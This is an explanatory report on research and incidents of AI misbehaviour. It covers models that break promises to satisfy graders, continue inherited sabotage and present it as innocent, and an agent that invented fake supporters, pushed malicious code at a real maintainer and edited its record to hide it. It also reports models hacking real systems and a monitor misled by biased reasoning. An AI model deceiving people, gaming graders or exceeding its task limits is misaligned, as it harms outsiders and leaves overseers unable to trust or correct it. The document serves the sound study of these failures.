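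Sycophancy has since become a problem in real products. But developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with automatic graders instead of users' ratings, and researchers have begun to ask whether models learn to tailor their answers to those graders too.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model tries to get high scores from whatever grades it, whether or not that is what its users want. This is hard to detect because a helpful model usually gets the same high scores.

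Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The documents never described how AIs behave, so the copies could not simply imitate behaviour they had read about.

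Each copy then faced a programming job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Late in training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

In the earlier version, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it). In the later version, the same belief multiplied those odds by about 68.

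The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions more often did what the grader favored when users or OpenAI's leaders wanted something else. When the conflict did not involve the grader, training made little difference. In one example, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but it gave an even one because it could see that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

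This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can teach a model to prioritize satisfying its grader, and that such a model will break promises to do so. But no customer used these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The honesty finding comes from a single test. The invented documents also mentioned honesty so often that the earlier version kept more promises regardless of how they described the grader. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

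vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in an open model, Olmo 3, and could not. This was one person's project for a training course, so it does not cast much doubt on the o3 result, but reward-seeking may depend on how a developer trains its models.

### Why training might spread it

The reason for expecting reward-seeking to spread is similar to natural selection. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high scores, so a trait that merely tends to accompany high scores can spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

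Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is success, *W* is average success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait succeed more often than attempts without it.

Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks and lies to the grader in ten of them. Eight of those ten succeed, compared with 45 of the 90 honest attempts. If training copies only the successful attempts, it will reward lying even though nobody intended it to, and the share of attempts that include a lie will rise from 10% to 15% (eight in 53). If the success rates stay the same, that share will reach 92% after ten rounds.

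*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed the pattern in a very simple simulated model with 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. Traits that correlated with high reward became more common and those that correlated with low reward became rarer, although the reward never depended on the traits themselves. The same mathematics implies that honesty would become more common if graders reliably caught lies.

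In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a formal framework for measuring these pressures. They want to identify which ones make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

One such pressure may be variety in training. *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy model of training, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, whereas knowing how to fix one kind of program helps only with that kind. The prediction depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Its author calls some of the other assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that a model's ordinary skill at a task doesn't help it when it is thinking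 about the grader. Whether the prediction is right matters a great deal, because developers keep making training more varied to produce more useful agents. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for the largest models.

A reward-seeking AI would manipulate people only when that raised its score. It would have had no reason to send the technician a copy of itself. But if its task had been to get some files onto a customer's machines by midnight, it might well have imitated her supervisor's voice.

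This is less frightening than an AI that plots over the long term. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that copies of a fitness-seeking AI generally don't share a goal, because each cares only about the reward for what it is doing at the moment. Many would also need few resources to be satisfied. Redwood thinks these AIs are more likely than ones that scheme for control of the world, and easier to defend against, but would still be enormously dangerous if they became wildly superhuman.

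An AI might please its grader only to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues cannot distinguish such an AI from one that seeks approval for its own sake, because both do what they think the grader wants while it is watching. Only the AI with another aim would fit step 2 of the argument, long-term planning.

### The "hot mess" alternative

On a rival account, AIs misbehave mostly because they are inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of models' error comes from repeating the same mistake and how much from making different mistakes each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

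error = bias² + variance.

Suppose we have an AI bookkeeper record the same £100 sale many times. If it always records £90, its average is £10 too low, so its bias² is 100 and its variance is zero. If it records £90 half the time and £110 the other half, its average is correct, so its bias² is zero and its variance is 100. Both versions have a total error of 100, but the first might be skimming money, while the second is just careless. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0% for the first version and 100% for the second.

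Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared a model's long and short attempts at the same question, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

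Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they improved faster at identifying the right goal than at pursuing it consistently. The researchers therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

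If they are right, an AI might lie to the technician and then forget to use the connection she had opened. Suppose a takeover needs 50 steps, and at each step the AI has a 90% chance of sticking to the plan. It would complete the plan only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it would succeed 61% of the time, so fairly small improvements in consistency could make a large difference. Agents now often finish day-long software tasks, which they could hardly do if their errors piled up uncorrected.

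The researchers' measure of incoherence also suits some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. Suppose we score each run as 1 if the AI manipulates someone and 0 otherwise, and the right score is always 0. If the AI manipulates people in a fraction *p* of identical runs, its bias² is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is 1 − *p*. Claude Opus 4's blackmail, which occurred in 96% of runs, would be only 4% incoherent. But an AI that tells a cunning lie in one run out of 100 would be 99% incoherent, even though that one lie might be enough to get a firewall opened.

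The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a known right answer, which they believe did not reward the wrong thing. They worry that bias would dominate if training did. Højmark and colleagues created that situation by making what the grader rewarded conflict with what the developers wanted, and the late version of o3 followed the grader quite consistently. A model might therefore seek reward when it has a clear idea of what the grader rewards, and behave incoherently on long tasks when it does not.

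| What drives the behaviour | Whom the AI would manipulate | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting misaligned goal | Anyone who could help or hinder the goal | When manipulation no longer served the goal |
| Reward-seeking | Graders, and anyone whose help would raise its score | When it expected graders to punish manipulation |
| Incoherence | Whoever it happened to be dealing with | Often quite soon, because it would not stick to a plan |

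### A search for sabotage that found none

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has looked for misbehaviour in situations that models already face at work. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four of Anthropic's 2026 models as researchers inside a fictional AI company. In some of the 297 scenarios, the research threatened the model's own continued operation. A model that secretly sabotaged the research would be deceiving the people who relied on it.

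None of the four models, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, sabotaged anything unprompted. Unlike in the blackmail study, the models could simply do the job. The result suggests that a motive for sabotage is not enough to make these models attempt it when they have an honest option.

The tests could still have missed something rare. A model that sabotaged one task in 10,000, on average, would have a 97% chance of completing 297 tasks without sabotaging any. If a company gave that model 100,000 tasks a day, it would sabotage about ten of them.

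UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. The researchers gave each model a record of earlier work, presented as the model's own, in which an AI had started to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

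A model would rarely inherit a saboteur's work in real life, though it could happen where several models share a project. A model that never started sabotage would sometimes continue it when given a record in which it appeared as a saboteur, which fits the idea that a model's motives depend on the character it is playing.

### When a model knows that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can change how the model behaves, and OpenAI reports that it has influenced the results of alignment tests. All four models in the sabotage study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. This makes the absence of sabotage less reassuring, though it does not prove that the models were thinking about being tested while they worked.

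Alarming results have the same problem. A model that recognises a test may treat it as fiction in which nobody can get hurt, or may infer that the researchers want dramatic behaviour. It might then blackmail an invented executive even if it would never do so to a real one.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests and recognises 90% of them as tests. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 10%, so it misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. If it instead misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is fictional, its rate in situations it thinks are real is zero. A 2% rate in tests could therefore come from a model that is quite dangerous or from one that is safe.

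In one variant of Anthropic's blackmail study, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing a role in what it took to be a test, but doesn't disprove it, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded. Something else about its reasoning in those runs might have led both to the blackmail and to the belief that the situation was real.

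Tests for reward-seeking are particularly easy to spoil. If researchers tell a model that its grader prefers one thing and its users another, it may realise what they are testing and side with the users to get a better mark. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat such a conflict as a test and write the code that users preferred. This is partly why they taught models about graders through invented documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the task.

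Researchers also can't rely on a model to write down that it suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

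## Incidents in which AI agents tried to manipulate real people

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In late July 2026, an AI agent that UK AISI was testing tried to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. This is the clearest case so far of an AI trying to manipulate a real person without being told to.

### The July 2026 incident

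UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks that the institute uses to measure how well models can hack. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs, and in each run an agent had to break into a network and find a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

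In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to reach its target through an open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent looked up the maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code, and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

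This was social engineering, and also deception, because the supporters did not exist. Inventing supporters is a way to pressure people to conform, which is one of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues list.

The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in a sealed-off environment. In another of the 19 actions, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

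The agents did all this between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid tricking people. In some runs it also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the rules. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But the misconfiguration can't fully explain it, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

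Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often these models misbehave. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The filters were also off in these runs, and ordinary customers can't use the models that way.

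### Replaying the attack

UK AISI and Anthropic each investigated further and published their findings on 23 October. The agent's reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so the obvious excuse for it was that it had taken the maintainer for a fictional character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this excuse for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*.

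On a long task, a model runs out of room for the record of its work, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They had the model continue from the edited summary while another AI simulated responses from the internet, so nobody could get hurt. They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

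Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. But about four were enough that, when the researchers interrupted and asked, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules.

The researchers then added an instruction to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, which they found concerning, but that was down from 25. The direct instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than learning that a real person would suffer. In the milk-van formula, *C* seems to have depended mostly on what the task's rules forbade and very little on the victim. A model like this is safe only if someone has thought to forbid each harmful thing it might do, and UK AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid social engineering.

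Every one of these replays began after the agent had already chosen its plan, so they measure how hard it was to turn Mythos 5 back, rather than how readily it would have started an attack. The researchers also counted a model as continuing the attack if it was only preparing one. The replays were simulations, and the model may sometimes have noticed that.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

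This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a model's motives by asking it. Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer were as humane as GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad about the tumours, but they did not predict how Mythos 5 acted when it had a task to finish.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in their answers. In the most common one, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's code and inferred that the maintainer was an AI the examiners had planted as bait, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a fair exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This argument is circular, because the exercise did not require the attack. Sometimes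 it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole world was artificial.

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had simply been confused, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models also made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably using "motivated reasoning" so that it could finish the task. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them carry on, but they couldn't check this because they lacked the necessary access to Anthropic's training.

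Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harming real people or systems.

Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both investigations describe the failing named in the headline of Arghire's (2026) report, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Anthropic had already found the same kind of biased reasoning when it investigated four incidents of its own.

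### Anthropic's four incidents

In those four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Their filters were off, as in the UK tests. Anthropic describes what happened:

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
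| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied users' data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target |
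| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

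Its experiments on the Mythos 5 case help explain why. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous, but evidence that was merely clearer did not change its behaviour much.

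Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased, but that they stayed within their assigned task. It found no sign that they hid what they had done, worked with other agents or pursued any further goal. The agent in the UK incident did hide what it had done, by editing its earlier activity to look innocent. It also tried to manipulate people directly. A malicious package tricks whoever installs it, but nobody had to argue with Mythos 5 about whether to install it.

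Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 wrote that reasoning with the monitor in mind. But a model that has convinced itself of something false can mislead its overseers unintentionally, which would make step 6 more likely even if the model had no wish to escape supervision. In the same tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on its general-release model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

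### Better training, or suspicion of a test?

UK AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them to find out how common this behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what it usually wrote when it stopped before trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
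|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look far better, but they are also much more likely to suspect that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The institute therefore does not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

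Anthropic is more inclined to credit training for newer models' better behavior. In September, it suggested that changes to its training had reduced biased reasoning, and reported that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the company and the institute still disagreed in October about the cause of the improvement.

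Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing old and new models only in runs where neither suspects a test could help separate the two, but a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's latest safety report hardly addresses the question. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but its report gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

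Newer models also did much worse in Anthropic's reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident, where the task could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two newer models had scored 1% and 0.3% in the institute's test, so a low score in one set of scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here.

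OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. It still broke the rules of its task, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes it creating fake identities to deceive developers, as Mythos 5 had done. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past them.

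Tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other companies' models, though it noted occasional reckless actions. After the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

### Transcripts that people make public

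All these incidents took place in hacking tests. Researchers can look for similar behaviour outside such tests by collecting conversations that users have published. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has reviewed more than 183,000 public transcripts.

A collection like this can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, but it can't show how common they are, because people publish conversations that shock or amuse them and seldom publish the rest. Suppose an AI deceives its user in one conversation in 10,000, and users publish one in ten of those conversations but only one in 10,000 of the others. Deception would then appear in about 9% of the published transcripts, roughly 900 times its true rate.

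Published transcripts may also be jokes or fakes, or leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the AI to misbehave. If alarming examples become more common over time, the cause could be worse behaviour, more users or a trend of posting them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for cases like its own is less prone to this problem, because the company did not rely on users to select them. The search found no further incidents as severe as the four, but it covered tests, training and similar internal work rather than customers' conversations.

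### Deception as a means to a task

The UK incident is the best real-world evidence for step 4, the claim that an AI will find manipulation more useful than the alternatives. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. It kept looking for a way to complete a difficult task until it came to a person who could let it in. Karnofsky's example of a television-buying assistant was meant to illustrate this behavior, but the agent went further than lying about a price.

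The incident also gives some support to step 3, that an AI would need people, because even a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 turned to them when it was stuck.

The incident gives much less support to steps 1 and 2. As far as anyone can tell, the agent was trying to finish an exercise its testers had set. It did not seek money or power for later use, or try to break out of the sealed system that separated it from the institute's other computers. It resembles the milk-delivery AI that lied to the guard at the gate. A reward-seeking model might behave the same way. The offers to cooperate with other agents are more worrying, but those agents were all working on the same challenge.

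Critics can fairly add that this was a hacking exercise. Human attackers often trick people, so a model playing an attacker may have treated social engineering as part of the task. The 100 follow-up scenarios varied widely but were also all hacking challenges, and the institute says it does not know how far its findings apply to other work. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack. An agent selling insurance or managing a warehouse might never invent a crowd of supporters, although a person could block its progress too.

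The attempt failed at steps 5 and 6. The maintainer read the code and wasn't swayed by the invented supporters, and the member of the public took an ordinary precaution. Both this failure and the institute's response fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar safety measures can cope with AI. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and changed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work. But UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

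The maintainer also had three advantages that the technician at the data centre lacked, as many other targets would. Reviewing strangers' code is part of a maintainer's job, the code was available to inspect, and someone had publicly challenged the change.

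## Studies of harm from chatbots in ordinary use

The agent in the UK incident deceived people because they were an obstacle to finishing a task. A chatbot can also lead someone into harm when its only task is to answer them. It often does this through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a candle shop whose rent would exceed its likely sales. The chatbot could tell him about this problem, or it could flatter him by calling the plan brave. Users click "thumbs up" more often for flattering answers, and if the developer counts those clicks towards the model's score, training strengthens whatever produced the flattery. The model then becomes more likely to flatter the next person about a different plan. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it and the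 model has no goal involving the man.

Developers combine several scores, so flattery becomes more common only if users' ratings count for enough. Suppose an honest answer scores 100 for accuracy and 60 with users, while a flattering one scores 70 for accuracy and 80 with users. In a weighted average, the flattering answer comes out ahead only if users' ratings get more than 60% of the weight.

| Weight given to users' ratings | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
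|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 75 |
| 60% | 76 | 76 |
| 70% | 72 | 77 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest change in the weights can reverse what a model learns in training, even when the users' and the grader's judgments stay the same.

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

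The company's checks also missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch one that has become too agreeable. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

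OpenAI wrote this account itself within days and called its explanation an early assessment. It was facing criticism, so it had a reason to describe a mistake rather than a choice. Still, it disclosed the embarrassing fact that it had overruled its testers, and Williams and colleagues had produced the same mechanism with simulated users in 2024. Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem, because users went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which appears in many of the worst cases that researchers have since studied.

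### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest study of such harm is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and in academia. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Another copy of Claude read the conversations and rated how serious each case was, so that no researcher had to read private messages.

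| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| A user in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | 300 |

The averages combine topics with very different rates of risk. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

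The false belief usually started with the user. Users arrived with a suspicion and asked something like "am I crazy?", and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". They then added to the theory and asked again. Some ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected, and most of those who adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, with some writing "It wasn't me".

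These rates are low, but a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. It is much harder to say how many people that would affect, because Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time and cannot tell how the cases are spread among users. If every conversation carried the same risk of adopting a distorted belief, someone who had ten conversations a week would have a 22% chance of adopting at least one within a year. If the cases are concentrated among a small number of people in trouble, as seems likely, those people face a high risk and most users face almost none.

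The researchers also cannot say what these users would have believed without Claude, since a friend or an internet forum might have confirmed the same suspicions. But people who regret taking a chatbot's advice seldom go back and tell it, so the researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than usual. An AI grader that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. So the training pressure that made GPT-4o sycophantic also exists at Anthropic. Risky conversations became more common in this collection between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

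### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Sycophantic chatbots give users what they ask for, but some companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, work against users' wishes when they try to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye (374 of 1,000) used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others said they existed only for the user or described grabbing the user's arm. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, never used these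 tactics.

The researchers then measured whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied in one of six ways. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them "one more thing" before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell. Guilt worked less well, and people stayed for 42 seconds when the companion begged them not to leave because it existed solely for them.

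People who had said they were leaving stayed out of curiosity when the companion hinted at a secret, and wrote more out of anger when it was pushy. Many others were being polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

These tactics are manipulation by any of the definitions that philosophers and DeepMind use, except perhaps Susser's, which requires the influence to be hidden, because a companion that grabs your arm is influencing you openly. But 82 extra seconds of chat is a very small harm. The participants were strangers to the companion and were paid to talk to it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using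 the app, so a company that used them might lose customers.

It is unclear why the apps behave like this. Their owners may have asked for clingy characters, training may have favoured replies that kept people typing, or the characters may be imitating needy lovers in fiction. Advertising revenue alone doesn't explain it, because Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika has none and had more than twice Chai's rate. Flourish had a rate of zero, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

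### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps regardless of the evidence against it. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in total. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. An AI labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time.

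The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They described users' ideas as having grand or historic significance, and in every log but one they claimed to have feelings or implied that they were conscious. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic.

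The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. The researchers checked 69 messages by hand in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. When users talked about hurting other people, in 82 messages, the chatbots discouraged violence only 17% of the time. They encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's main figures, though one passage gives the figure as 17%.

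*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which appears to use the same logs, reports that 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15% of the users'. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. This is good evidence of a feedback loop in these 19 cases. But a worsening illness could produce some of the same pattern by making a person write stranger messages that drew stranger replies.

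We can't estimate how common such harm is from nineteen people who came forward because they had been harmed. Hospital records are better for that. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them. Only three had previously been well and seemed to have developed symptoms because of the chatbot.

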